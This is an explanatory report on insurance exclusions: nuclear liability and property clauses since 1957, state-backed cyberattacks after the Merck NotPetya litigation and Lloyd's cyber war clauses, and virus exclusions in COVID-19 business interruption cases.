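Paragraph I prevents double cover by excluding injury or damage if the policyholder is also insured for it under a pool policy, so it mattered that a pool policy covered everyone who might be liable. The exclusion still applies after other claims have used up the pool policy's limit. Victims lost nothing by this where the government had promised to pay the excess. But plants that made reactor fuel had no such promise and could buy as little as $250,000 of cover, so their suppliers asked the pools for policies of their own.

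Paragraph I also excludes losses for which federal law required somebody to carry nuclear cover, or for which the government had agreed to pay. Government sites such as the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee might have no pool policy, and without this exclusion their suppliers' insurers could have faced very large claims that the government had already agreed to pay.

Paragraph II excludes first aid and medical payments after an accident at a nuclear facility. These small extras in a liability policy pay out regardless of fault, and the first aid cover had no dollar limit. A serious accident could have led to claims on every liability policy in the area.

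Paragraph III applies whether or not there is any other cover. It excludes harm from nuclear material that is at, or has escaped from, a facility the policyholder owns or operates, and harm from spent fuel or waste the policyholder has handled. Insurers wanted these risks only in the pools. For suppliers to nuclear facilities, the paragraph excludes all nuclear harm if the facility is outside the United States and Canada. If the facility is in either country, it excludes only damage to the facility and property there, which the owner could insure with the property pools.

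McClure illustrates the effect on suppliers with a company whose faulty valve causes an accident. If the valve was on an ordinary gas tank at the reactor site, and the tank explodes without releasing any radiation, the company's policy pays for everything except the valve. If the valve was in the reactor and radiation is released, the policy pays for injuries and for damage elsewhere, but not for damage to the plant. This assumes that nobody has bought a pool policy for the reactor. If somebody has, the pool insures the valve company, and paragraph I removes the ordinary cover.

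Paragraph IV defines a "nuclear facility" to include any reactor, any equipment for enriching uranium or handling spent fuel, and any place for storing nuclear waste. Equipment for processing plutonium or enriched uranium also counts, but only if the policyholder has more than 25 grams of plutonium or uranium-233, or 250 grams of uranium-235, on the premises. The drafters chose weights well below what a chain reaction needs. A workshop holding more than these amounts would have to go to the pools for cover instead of relying on its ordinary policy.

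These thresholds let an insurer settle whether a workshop counts as a nuclear facility by weighing the material, without deciding whether the work is dangerous. The exclusion refers to the Atomic Energy Act for the meaning of "nuclear material". According to Butler, this was because the statutory definitions were long and technical, and because the AEC could change them by regulation. If insurers had written their own definitions, they would have had to revise them whenever the AEC did.

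### What stayed in ordinary policies

Butler says that the exclusion could have been much shorter if insurers had not wanted to keep some nuclear risks in ordinary policies. They continued to cover uranium mines and refineries, because unenriched uranium is not very hazardous. They also covered magnesium alloys that contain a little thorium, and radioactive isotopes used in hospitals, laboratories and factories. As an example of a factory use, McClure mentions a gauge that measured the length of cigarettes as they were made.

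Much of this depends on the definition of "waste", which covers only material from a nuclear facility. An isotope thrown away by a hospital may be radioactive, but it is not waste under the exclusion. Laboratories that used radiation from cobalt also kept their ordinary cover, but those that used radiation from spent reactor fuel did not, because a crack in the fuel's metal casing could release extremely toxic material. By 1968 some insurers had become nervous about customers with unusually large stocks of isotopes, but the pools usually persuaded them to keep the business.

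Personal policies, such as home and car insurance, included only the part of paragraph I that deals with pool policies. If there was no pool policy, the home or car insurer could still have had to pay, but McClure writes that insurers thought this too unlikely to worry about. He also lists types of policy with no nuclear exclusion, including workers' compensation, burglary and, to his surprise, ocean marine. New York never approved the exclusion for car liability insurance, and Massachusetts never approved it for compulsory car liability insurance.

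In *Broad Form Nuclear Energy Liability Exclusion is not so broad*, Gregory (2019) advises insurers not to assume that the exclusion applies to every claim involving radiation. She says it is limited to losses that a nuclear policy covers or ought to cover, which fits Butler's account of its purpose. She also suggests that the material must be both at the policyholder's facility and in spent fuel or waste, but the wording joins those conditions with "or", so either is enough.

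### The property clause of 1957

Property insurers had a simpler clause, which they attached to virtually all fire policies in 1957. Until then, fire policies had mentioned nuclear energy only in their war exclusions, which referred to nuclear weapons. PropertyCasualty360's *Nuclear Exclusion Clauses In Property Insurance Forms*, a guide for insurance professionals, reprints the new clause, which excludes loss by "nuclear reaction or nuclear radiation or radioactive contamination", whether "direct or indirect, proximate or remote". The exclusion applies even if an insured peril, such as fire, caused or worsened the nuclear loss, an early use of what lawyers now call anti-concurrent wording.

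Unlike the liability exclusion, this clause specifies no weights and makes no exception for isotopes. If a hospital fire damaged a container of isotopes and contaminated a ward, the fire policy would pay for the burned furniture but not the contamination.

The clause makes an exception for direct loss by a fire that a nuclear reaction starts. The policy would therefore cover a warehouse that burned down after a reactor accident next door, but not one that was only contaminated. Boiler and machinery policies had no such exception and excluded any accident with a nuclear cause.

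Hospitals and factories that used isotopes wanted insurance for cleaning up after a spill, and fire insurers soon agreed to sell it as a write-back, an endorsement that restores excluded cover. It covered sudden and accidental contamination from material on the policyholder's own premises, as long as there was no reactor or reactor fuel there. Insurers could safely sell this cover because a spill inside one hospital would not cause claims from its neighbours. McClure still warned them to check their reinsurance treaties before selling it. Reinsurers typically covered only contamination by isotopes, so an insurer that wrote the endorsement for a laboratory studying tiny amounts of plutonium would have had no reinsurance for it.

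Nuclear damage was hard to separate from other damage inside a power plant. If a reactor building exploded, investigators might never establish whether the explosion had caused the release of radiation or the other way round. The property pools therefore insured nuclear sites against all risks, including ordinary fire, so that two insurers would not argue over the cause. The liability pools covered only nuclear harm, and site owners bought ordinary liability insurance for everything else.

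### Few claims, then Three Mile Island

The exclusions spared insurers few claims in their first decade. From 1957 to 1967 the liability pools' losses and expenses came to about $112,000. One of the two large claims followed the death of a worker in 1964 at a fuel plant in Rhode Island. The pools had agreed to refund, after ten years, any money they had set aside for losses but not used. In 1968 they refunded about 99% of what they had set aside from the 1958 premiums. McClure thought nobody yet knew whether the pools' prices were too high or too low. The property pools had larger losses, and in 1968 they expected to pay about $2 million because a reactor core had overheated at Lagoona Beach, Michigan.

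The 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to more claims under Price-Anderson than any other accident. The liability pools had $140 million available. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses reactors, describes how they used it in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025). Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend, and families returned several thousand dollars. The pools also paid the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. In total, the pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

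The pools could pay evacuees because their policy did not require actual contamination. In the standard form that the NRC publishes, property damage includes the loss of use of property evacuated because of an imminent danger of contamination. Ordinary home policies contained the 1957 clause instead, and the evacuation raised the question of whether they would cover a burglary at an empty house.

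Read literally, the clause let the insurer refuse claims for theft or vandalism in evacuated homes. Without the accident there would have been no evacuation, and the clause excluded nuclear losses even when they were "indirect" or "remote". But several insurers told the trade magazine National Underwriter that the exclusion did not apply to these claims, because neither theft nor vandalism was a direct result of contamination. PropertyCasualty360 concludes that the exclusion was less sweeping than its drafters had perhaps intended.

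That is weak evidence, because the insurers were answering a survey, and their answers would not bind a court or another insurer. They may also have answered generously because a few burglaries would cost them little. The accident left little contamination outside the plant, so it did not test whether insurers could refuse to pay thousands of owners for contaminated homes, the loss they had most wanted to avoid.

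PropertyCasualty360 also argues that the 1957 clause, by stating that a nuclear reaction is not "explosion" or "smoke", left ordinary explosion and smoke losses covered even if a nuclear reaction caused them. The drafters more likely wanted to stop policyholders from claiming for a nuclear reaction by calling it an explosion. The later home policy from ISO, the industry's drafting body, is clearer. It defines the nuclear hazard to include "any consequence" of a reaction, radiation or contamination, and does not treat loss caused by that hazard as loss by fire, explosion or smoke. Insurers could use those words to refuse the burglary claims they said in 1979 they would pay. The policy keeps the exception for a resulting fire.

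The Three Mile Island accident also illustrates the liability exclusion. PropertyCasualty360's *Nuclear Energy Liability Exclusion* (2009) considers a company that had supplied parts for the reactor. It says that paragraph III, the part of the exclusion that deals with suppliers, would apply only to damage to the plant and not to claims by its neighbours. If the parts had gone to Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, paragraph III would have applied to both. But under paragraph I, the supplier's ordinary policy would not have paid Three Mile Island's neighbours either, because the plant had a pool policy that insured everyone who was liable. The pool would have paid them.

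### Who would pay for an accident today

When the pools raised their liability capacity to $74 million in 1966, Congress reduced the government's promise from $500 million to $486 million, so the total stayed at $560 million. McClure reports that the government hoped to end its promise once private insurers could offer enough. The government has since given up most of its role for large reactors, but private insurance has replaced only a small part of it.

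The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current rules for reactors of at least 100 megawatts. Each site must have $500 million of private liability insurance, up from $450 million before January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. That provides $15 billion, and a 5% surcharge can bring the total, including the site's own insurance, to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay anything beyond that. The government's online copy of the rules, eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, showed the same per-site and per-reactor amounts in August 2026.

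Private insurance therefore provides only about 3% of the maximum. Consumer prices have risen more than elevenfold since 1957, so the $500 million is worth less than the $60 million the pools first offered was worth then. The price of tying up the money has changed little. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year on average, or 0.22% of its limit, close to the bank fees the pools considered in the 1950s.

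The rest of the money would come from the power companies. They would have to pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. No American accident has yet cost more than the first layer. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at an American site would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because reactor owners would have to contribute separately for each of the three reactors.

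Supporters of the Act argue that it guarantees victims prompt payment at little cost to taxpayers. Critics consider it a subsidy, because the nuclear industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents it could cause. Reactors below 100 megawatts still have the old arrangement, in which the government pays the difference between their required insurance and $560 million, and this could matter for some of the small reactors that companies hope to build. In 2024 Congress extended the government's authority to cover new reactors until the end of 2065.

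The NRC says that all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them. That is a fair summary for a home near a reactor, but the liability exclusion still doesn't apply to isotopes or to small quantities of fissile material, for which the current ISO version keeps the thresholds of 25 and 250 grams. American Nuclear Insurers, now the only American pool that sells nuclear liability cover, says on the *Insurance* page of its website that its main policy "dovetails closely" with the exclusion.

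The London market also defines its exclusion partly by what the pools cover. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Nuclear Energy Risks Exclusion*, a model clause from July 2023, excludes property at nuclear power stations and other sites that handle nuclear material. It excludes any other property that the local nuclear pool would insure, but only as far as that pool requires. Finished isotopes for medicine, farming and industry remain outside the definition of nuclear material, much as they did in 1958. The clause also applies to fusion reactors, although no commercial fusion plant was operating when the association published it.

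## Why did the old war exclusion fail against a state-backed cyberattack?

Property insurers' war exclusions relied on words such as "hostile" and "warlike", whereas the nuclear exclusions specify the kind of site and the weight of material on it. Courts had mostly interpreted the war exclusions' wording in cases about bombs, hijackings and gunfire. In June 2017 malware called NotPetya disabled computers around the world, and the drug company Merck spent more than five years in court with its insurers over whether those words applied to the attack.

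### Merck's claim

The attack began with M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that companies used to send tax and invoice data to the Ukrainian government. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), somebody broke into its developer's systems before mid-April 2017 and hid a back door in the software updates. A Merck server in Ukraine installed those updates automatically. On June 27 the NotPetya malware infected about 10,000 Merck machines within ninety seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in all. The malware encrypted data and demanded a ransom, but most victims could not recover their files. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft.

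Merck said the malware had cost it more than $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. Its 26 all-risks property policies together provided $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. These were not cyber policies, but they defined physical damage to include corrupted data and software. Another clause covered lost business when a malicious act against Merck stopped its computers from working. The insurers therefore had to pay unless an exclusion applied.

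Most of Merck's insurers refused to pay in August 2018, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, a military force or an agent of either. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely behind the attack. The American and British governments had publicly blamed the Russian military that February, but in court the parties disputed who was responsible. Many of the insurers settled. Eight were left by the time of the appeal, with about $699 million at stake, just under 40% of Merck's total cover.

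### What counts as a hostile act

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya and relied on the word "hostile" instead. They wanted the court to give that word its broadest dictionary meaning, which would cover any government action showing "ill will or a desire to harm". The main trade association for American property insurers supported them. The insurers also cited a 1992 New Jersey case in which a war exclusion applied to veterans' claims over the herbicide Agent Orange, although the exclusion did not mention herbicides. By the same reasoning, an exclusion would not have to mention malware to apply to it.

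Merck maintained that the clause dealt with traditional warfare, and the trial judge agreed in December 2021. He reasoned that both sides knew cyberattacks were becoming more common, yet the insurers had left the wording virtually unchanged for years. On appeal, a group of law professors and former government lawyers supported Merck, arguing that "hostilities" is a technical term for armed force between rival states. A group of insurance scholars pointed out that the insurers could have used existing wording to exclude or limit cyber losses.

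The appeal court upheld the trial judge's ruling on May 1, 2023. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that a court must give the words of an exclusion their narrowest meaning. It then reviewed older cases and found a clear link to war wherever an exclusion had applied. One involved Agent Orange, which had no foreseeable use except to wage war in Vietnam. In another, a flare from an unidentified aircraft burned down a milk plant near Saigon, and the exclusion applied because the flare was part of a military operation. The judges in that case had remarked that even putting out a navigation light could be a hostile act, which implies that a hostile act doesn't need a weapon, but they were talking about acts in a war.

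On the wording alone, the insurers had a better case than the ruling suggests. The exclusion applies in peacetime, and it lists governments separately from military forces, which is hard to explain if only military action counts. The law firm Kennedys, in *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, argued that the trial judge had added an undefined idea of "traditional" war to the clause and ignored the word "hostile". But the insurers' reading, which covered any government action showing ill will, was too broad. It would apply to a customs officer who smashed a company's shipment out of spite, and few policyholders would expect a war exclusion to do that.

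The appeal court's account of the facts is more open to question. It described the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective", but it did not decide who was responsible. It looked mainly at the target, a company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014. If the Russian military released NotPetya to damage Ukraine, the attack may well have had a military objective, and Merck's computers were collateral damage.

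New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the case. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) reported that the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before oral argument. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal. The settlement left the appeal court's ruling in place in New Jersey, but that ruling does not bind courts in other states. The appeal judges also declined to say which cyberattacks the old clause might exclude.

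Zurich refused a NotPetya claim of about $100 million from the food company Mondelez, citing an exclusion with almost the same wording. Mondelez sued in Illinois in 2018, and the two sides settled in 2022 before the court decided whether the exclusion applied.

### Lloyd's demands a clearer exclusion

Lloyd's began tightening its rules before any court ruled for Merck. By July 2020 it required nearly every policy to exclude war, and in November 2021, eleven days before the trial judge's decision, the Lloyd's Market Association issued four model clauses for cyber policies. Its bulletin, *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses* (2021), explains that the four clauses let underwriters choose how much cover to leave for attacks short of war.

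Lloyd's went further on August 16, 2022, in bulletin Y5381. From March 31, 2023, every standalone cyber policy in its market had to exclude losses from certain state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise, according to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023). Each policy had to exclude war, unless another clause already did, and state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. It also had to state whether it still covered computers outside the impaired state, include a robust method for deciding which state was behind an attack, and define its key terms.

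These rules apply to cyber policies, whereas Merck had claimed on property policies. Lloyd's was worried about losses accumulating across the growing cyber market. Its successor bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), accepted that some state-backed attacks pose no systemic risk and that systemic risk has other sources. But it reasoned that a state may attack in order to disrupt another state, and so may design its attacks to cause widespread failure.

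The 2024 bulletin sorts insurers' clauses into seven types. Lloyd's stopped granting exemptions for clauses that broke its rules (type 6) and, from July 2024, banned policies with non-compliant wording or no clause (type 7). It also banned type 4, which covers cyberattacks that are part of a conventional war if the policyholder's computers are outside the warring countries. From January 2025 an insurer could give that cover only in express terms, for example as a separate product. Lloyd's explains in its guidance on war risks that a court may read cover that is not expressly stated more widely than the insurer intended.

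Lloyd's applied the same rules to reinsurance, with a slightly longer transition. The German reinsurer Munich Re, one of the largest cyber underwriters, supported the change. Its own *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) uses almost the same test of harm to a state.

### How much harm, and to whom

The old exclusion depended on what kind of act caused the loss. Most of the new clauses depend on what the act did to a country. The association's revised model, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dates from January 2023 and is known as 4A. It defines a "cyber operation" as a state's use of a computer system to disrupt other systems or to copy, alter or destroy their data. It excludes three kinds of loss:

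1. Loss arising "directly or indirectly" from a war, which means armed conflict involving physical force, whether or not anyone has declared it.
2. Loss from a cyber operation that is part of a war or of the immediate preparation for one.
3. Loss from a cyber operation that turns a country into an "impacted state".

A country becomes an impacted state if the operation has a "major detrimental impact" on its security or defence, or if the breakdown of an essential service, such as banking, health care or utilities, has that impact on how the country functions. The insurer doesn't have to show that anyone acted like a soldier, which is the point on which Merck's insurers lost.

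The third exclusion has an exception for the policyholder's or its suppliers' computers outside the impacted state. A company in Ohio would keep its cover if an attack on Poland's banks spread to its network. The first two exclusions have no such exception. Clause 3A, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3*, uses the same threshold but has no exception. Clause 1A, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), has no threshold and excludes every state cyber operation, including the theft of one company's files.

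No clause gives a numerical threshold for "major". The nuclear exclusion sets its thresholds in grams, but there is no comparable measure of whether two days without card payments has had a major impact on a country. The Australian law firm Allens made this complaint about the first version in *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022), noting that the key terms were undefined and the clauses untested. Courts read unclear words against the insurer, so borderline cases should tend to favour the policyholder.

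Many insurers have also written their own versions. *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists more than 30 that the association has assessed against Lloyd's rules. Several, including some from AIG and Zurich, do not apply the harm exclusion when the attack affects only the policyholder. A version from the broker Marsh extends this exception to attacks on only one provider of essential services. An insurer can afford to pay for a state's attack on a single hospital group, but a national blackout would bring claims from thousands of customers.

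### Who says which state did it

All these clauses apply only to attacks with a state behind them, so they don't exclude attacks by criminals or by AI agents that no state directs. The insurer has to show which state was responsible, but governments often blame another country based on intelligence they won't release.

The association's first attempt, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* from November 2021, relied mainly on the government of the country where the affected computer was located to determine whether a state was behind the attack. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference, and the parties agreed that "no loss shall be paid". If the government took too long or could not decide, the insurer had to prove state involvement with other evidence.

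This would have worked badly for Merck. Its computers were in many countries, so several governments might have had a say and disagreed. The company would also have had to wait more than seven months, until the American and British statements of February 2018, before its insurers owed it anything. A government may have diplomatic reasons to stay silent, and the policyholder would have borne the cost of the delay.

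The January 2023 revision dropped the rule against payment. Under 4A, the insurer and the policyholder both consider any available "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include an official statement, and the insurer still has to prove that the exclusion applies. The revision also removed an exclusion for retaliation among seven named powers, which was similar to the five-powers clause in marine policies. The association shortened and simplified the text with input from Munich Re and the brokers Marsh and Aon, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023).

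The revised definition of a state's involvement is also narrower. The 2021 definition covered cyber operations "by or on behalf of" a state, while the 2023 version covers those carried out by a state, at its direction or under its control. Kroll's finding that NotPetya's creators worked "for or on behalf of" Russia would have met the older test almost word for word, but under 4A an insurer would need evidence that Russia directed or controlled them. An attack by a gang that a government merely tolerates would probably fall outside the 2023 definition.

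Each clause also has a "B" version without the attribution paragraph. Lloyd's accepts these versions only if the firm using them explains how it expects to deal with attribution. Under these versions, the insurer still has to prove that a state was involved, but the court decides how to determine that.

### NotPetya under the new clauses

If Merck had made its 2017 claim on a cyber policy containing 4A, the insurer would first have had to prove that Russia carried out, directed or controlled the attack, and the evidence for that was fairly strong. The insurer would then have had to prove that Ukraine had become an impacted state. It would have had a good argument, because NotPetya hit Ukrainian banks, ministries, power companies and Kyiv's main airport, but Merck could have replied that most services recovered within days.

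Even if the insurer proved both, it would save little money. 4A excludes only "that part" of a loss that falls within it, and the exception would preserve cover for every Merck computer outside Ukraine, which was nearly all of them. If the court followed the California rule that the policyholder must prove an exception, Merck might have to show where its computers were, but it could do that from an inventory.

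The insurer would have a strong reason to argue that NotPetya was part of the war in eastern Ukraine, because neither war exclusion has an exception for computers elsewhere. The clause applies to rebellion and civil war as well as fighting between states, so the insurer would not have to prove that Russian troops were fighting in Ukraine in 2017, only that the attack was part of the conflict. Or it could argue that the loss arose "indirectly" from the war. An English court might accept that, because the court in the Nord Stream case read similar words broadly. The New Jersey court would probably want a closer link, since it cited with approval a 1922 ruling that a collision between merchant ships in a wartime convoy was not a war loss.

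The table shows the result for each type of clause. For types 1 to 4, the insurer must also prove that a state was behind the attack.

| Type | What it excludes | What else the insurer must prove to refuse Merck's losses outside Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (such as 1A) | Every state-backed cyberattack | Nothing |
| 2 (such as 3A) | Attacks that are part of a war, and attacks that significantly impair a state | Either serious harm to Ukraine or a link to the war |
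| 3 (such as 4A) | The same, except for losses outside the impaired state when there is no war | A link to the war |
| 4 (banned since 2025) | The same as type 3, except for losses outside the warring states | Probably no exclusion would apply |
| 5 | Uses the same structure, but judges impairment by whether a state responds with force and by broad damage to infrastructure | A link to the war, a state's use of force in response, or widespread infrastructure failure |

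A type 3 clause, the most common on the association's list, would leave insurers paying for most of a second NotPetya unless they could tie the attack to a war. Its threshold concerns damage to one country, while NotPetya's cost to insurers came largely from multinational companies elsewhere. Insurers that want to avoid so many claims from one attack need a type 1 or type 2 clause, or a low limit on what they will pay.

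On its web page for the clauses, the association confirms that they comply with Lloyd's rules but gives no advice on whether they will be effective as exclusions. That depends partly on which country's law applies.

### The American revision of 2026

American insurers took a more modest step. ISO filed a revised war exclusion for general liability policies, reprinted by PropertyCasualty360, with a proposed starting date of January 1, 2026. The exclusion still covers war, "warlike action by a military force", and insurrection or rebellion. The only change is a new sentence stating that it applies regardless of the means used, "including, but not limited to, cyber means". Insurers that use ISO's forms must attach the revision. ISO proposed the same sentence for commercial property policies from June 1, 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360.

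The new sentence addresses the trial judge's point that insurers had done nothing to warn Merck about cyberattacks, but it would not have won them the case. ISO's exclusion doesn't contain the word "hostile", on which Merck's insurers relied, and they had conceded that "warlike" might not fit. An insurer using the ISO form would have to prove that a military force released the malware and that destroying a drug company's files was a warlike act before the sentence on cyber means could help.

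ISO says the change reinforces what the exclusion already meant and does not affect cover. That reading helps insurers with claims on older policies, since it implies that the old wording always applied to cyberattacks in a war. Policyholders can answer that ISO would not have needed the new sentence if the old wording had been clear. Either way, ISO has not set a threshold of harm to a state or a method for attributing attacks. A multinational could therefore have a London cyber policy that excludes an attack because it crippled a country's banks, and an American property policy that covers the same attack because it was not warlike.

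## How did insurers exclude pandemics before and after COVID-19?

Merck's insurers lost partly because they had kept old wording while the risk changed. American property insurers acted sooner on disease and had a virus exclusion from 2006, more than thirteen years before COVID-19 closed their customers' businesses. Many British insurers, by contrast, had sold small businesses policies that expressly covered infectious disease. Courts ruled against most American businesses that sued over pandemic losses, while British insurers had paid about £1.7 billion by March 2023.

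### Hong Kong's hotels and SARS

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, spread from southern China in early 2003 and killed nearly 800 people. It also drove guests away from Hong Kong hotels that had no patients inside. Some of these hotels were insured for the lost business, and one dispute reached the territory's highest court. Clyde & Co's *Hong Kong Insurance Update* (2012) quotes the policy, which covered business lost because of infectious disease, food poisoning or vermin on the premises. It also covered losses from any "notifiable" human disease within 25 miles, meaning one that doctors must report to the authorities.

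The policyholders had no outbreak on their own premises, so they claimed under the 25-mile wording. A 25-mile radius around a hotel on the harbour takes in all of Hong Kong, so the distance limit did not protect the insurer. The requirement that the disease be "notifiable" did exclude some of the hotels' losses, because the court held that cover began only on March 27, 2003, when Hong Kong added SARS to its statutory list.

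The clause listed disease alongside vermin and food poisoning, which suggests its drafters were thinking of a problem at one hotel or in one district. But SARS affected every hotel in the city in the same month.

### The exclusion of 2006

American insurers acted three years after SARS, when many people feared a bird flu pandemic. On July 6, 2006, ISO announced a new endorsement, CP 01 40. *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006) sets out its full text. The endorsement excludes "loss or damage caused by or resulting from any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" that can make people ill. It applies to the whole property policy, including cover for lost income, the extra expense of staying open, and losses when a public authority closes off the premises.

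ISO proposed that the form take effect on January 1, 2007. It filed a slightly different version in New York and four other jurisdictions that had not adopted its mould exclusion. ISO's *Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus or Bacteria* (2006) made the same change to its package policy for small businesses. A smaller drafting body, the American Association of Insurance Services, filed its own exclusion nationwide that autumn. According to Insurance Journal (2006), that version also excluded any loss "relating to" a microorganism, which is broader than ISO's wording.

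ISO told regulators that the exclusion would clarify what policies already meant. It noted in its filing that the standard pollution exclusion mentioned contaminants, but some courts applied pollution exclusions narrowly. It gave SARS, bird flu, legionella and anthrax as examples of what the new exclusion was meant to address. ISO maintained that property policies "have not been a source of recovery" for contamination by disease, but worried that a pandemic would lead policyholders to try to claim for it.

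That account oversimplified the past. In 2005 a federal appeals court had allowed a family to pursue a claim on their home policy for E. coli bacteria in their well. In the same filing, ISO conceded that buildings and goods could "arguably" become contaminated, and it listed decontamination and business interruption among the potential claims.

Policyholders later relied heavily on those concessions. In a brief to California's highest court, California Pizza Kitchen (2023) and other businesses argued that ISO had told the state's regulators that the standard wording could cover virus losses, and that the exclusion would have had no purpose if it could not. ISO's filing gives them only modest support, since ISO acknowledged that policyholders might argue for cover and said it wanted to prevent the dispute.

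Others relied on regulatory estoppel, a doctrine in some states that stops an insurer from contradicting in court what it told regulators. According to LexBlog, when Ridley Park Fitness sued, its insurer replied that ISO had openly disclosed that pandemics were not covered. The judge wanted the facts established before ruling.

California's highest court never decided whether public policy could make a virus exclusion unenforceable. It had agreed to consider the question in a case about two Napa Valley restaurants, but dropped the case in September 2024, according to Law360's *Mealey's Coronavirus* (2024). The court had just ruled for the insurer Hartford in *John's Grill*. Hartford's policy excluded viruses, then restored cover if the virus resulted from a listed event such as a windstorm. The restaurant called the restored cover worthless, but the court enforced the policy as written.

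ISO's forms are optional, so insurers decided whether to attach the exclusion, and most did. In 2020 the NAIC, the association of state regulators, collected data on nearly eight million business policies with business interruption cover. It found that 83% excluded viruses, disease or pandemics, and 98% required physical loss.

In February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most of the United States, ISO also drafted two optional endorsements to restore some cover for income lost because of certain government orders relating to the coronavirus, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurance industry response* (2020). Neither would have paid for disinfecting a building. ISO didn't provide loss costs, the estimates of average claims that insurers usually use to set prices, so any insurer that wanted to sell the cover had to guess at a price.

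### "Direct physical loss" in American courts

Business interruption cover is normally part of a property policy. It replaces income lost while a business is shut, but only if the shutdown results from "direct physical loss of or damage to" property. If a fire destroys a restaurant's kitchen, the insurer pays for the repairs and the income lost in the meantime. In March 2020, governors closed restaurants even though their kitchens were undamaged.

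The policyholders mainly argued that the virus physically altered a building by settling on its surfaces and hanging in its air. They also argued that "loss" had to mean something different from "damage", so a restaurant that could not use its dining room had lost it. Insurers replied that a cleaner could remove the virus with a cloth, and that the policies paid until the property had been repaired or replaced, which makes little sense if there is nothing to repair.

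Most judges agreed with the insurers. One of the earliest rulings concerned Social Life Magazine in New York. The federal judge in that case remarked that COVID-19 "damages lungs. It does not damage printing presses" (Hinshaw, *Where We Stand*). In July 2021 a federal judge in Illinois rejected a claim by fitness centre operators, reasoning that paying for losses from closure orders alone would in effect remove the word "physical" from the contract (Crowell & Moring, *Insurers' COVID-19 Notepad*, 2021).

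A tracker run by Tom Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, listed about 2,227 of these cases by the end of February 2022, of which 1,974 involved business interruption, according to Claims Journal's *Viewpoint* (2022). Most early rulings were on motions to dismiss, in which the insurer argues that it should win even if everything the policyholder alleges is true. If the motion fails, the case continues, but the policyholder has not yet won.

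At first, the virus exclusion seemed to decide the outcome. On October 29, 2020, Baker, in *Virus exclusions*, counted these results:

| | Virus exclusion | No virus exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's motion granted | 24 | 7 |
| Insurer's motion denied | 5 | 9 |
| Insurer's success rate | 83% | 44% |

These small numbers came from an unusual group of cases. *Recent Policyholder Victories in US Coronavirus Insurance Coverage Litigation* (2021), by Covington, a law firm that represents policyholders, notes that small and mid-sized businesses brought many of the first suits, often as class actions run by lawyers who specialised in other fields. Many of these businesses had the ISO exclusion in their policies. Covington expected better-prepared cases to do better, particularly in state courts.

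Baker found that policyholders did somewhat better when their policies had no virus exclusion, but this helped them little in the long run. By mid-December 2021 insurers had won more than 95% of 570 federal rulings on motions to dismiss and more than 76% of 176 state ones, according to JD Supra's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage Litigation*. Courts usually ruled for insurers because there was no physical loss or damage, which defeats a claim whether or not the policy mentions viruses. Law360's *COVID-19 Map*, a separate tracker, lists 515 federal suits dismissed and another 130 that insurers won before trial. The insurer also won the only federal case to reach a jury, in Missouri.

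Several policyholders who won in trial courts lost on appeal. A New Hampshire hotel group had policies from several insurers, most with an exclusion for "microorganisms" whose definition didn't include the word "virus". As Baker recounts, the trial judge held that this exclusion did not apply to COVID-19 and ruled for the hotels. Only Axis, whose exclusion named viruses, won. New Hampshire's Supreme Court reversed the ruling for the hotels in 2023 because they had suffered no physical loss, so the other insurers did not need an exclusion.

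Pennsylvania followed a similar course. A state judge found that the virus could cause physical loss at a gym, partly because the policy excluded viruses from a different type of cover and so led the gym to expect that its business interruption cover included them, according to Law360's *Virus' Presence Means 'Direct Physical Loss,' Pa. Judge Rules*. Another judge ruled for a dentist, but the state's Supreme Court decided that case for the insurer in 2024. California's Supreme Court held the same year that the virus's presence alone generally does not cause physical loss or damage.

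In North Carolina, by contrast, a group of restaurants won one of the earliest rulings for policyholders in October 2020, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in December 2024. The court found that a reasonable policyholder could understand "direct physical loss" to include losing the use of a dining room under a government order. On the same day, it ruled against Cato, a clothing retailer, because Cato's policy excluded contamination by viruses.

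### The British test case

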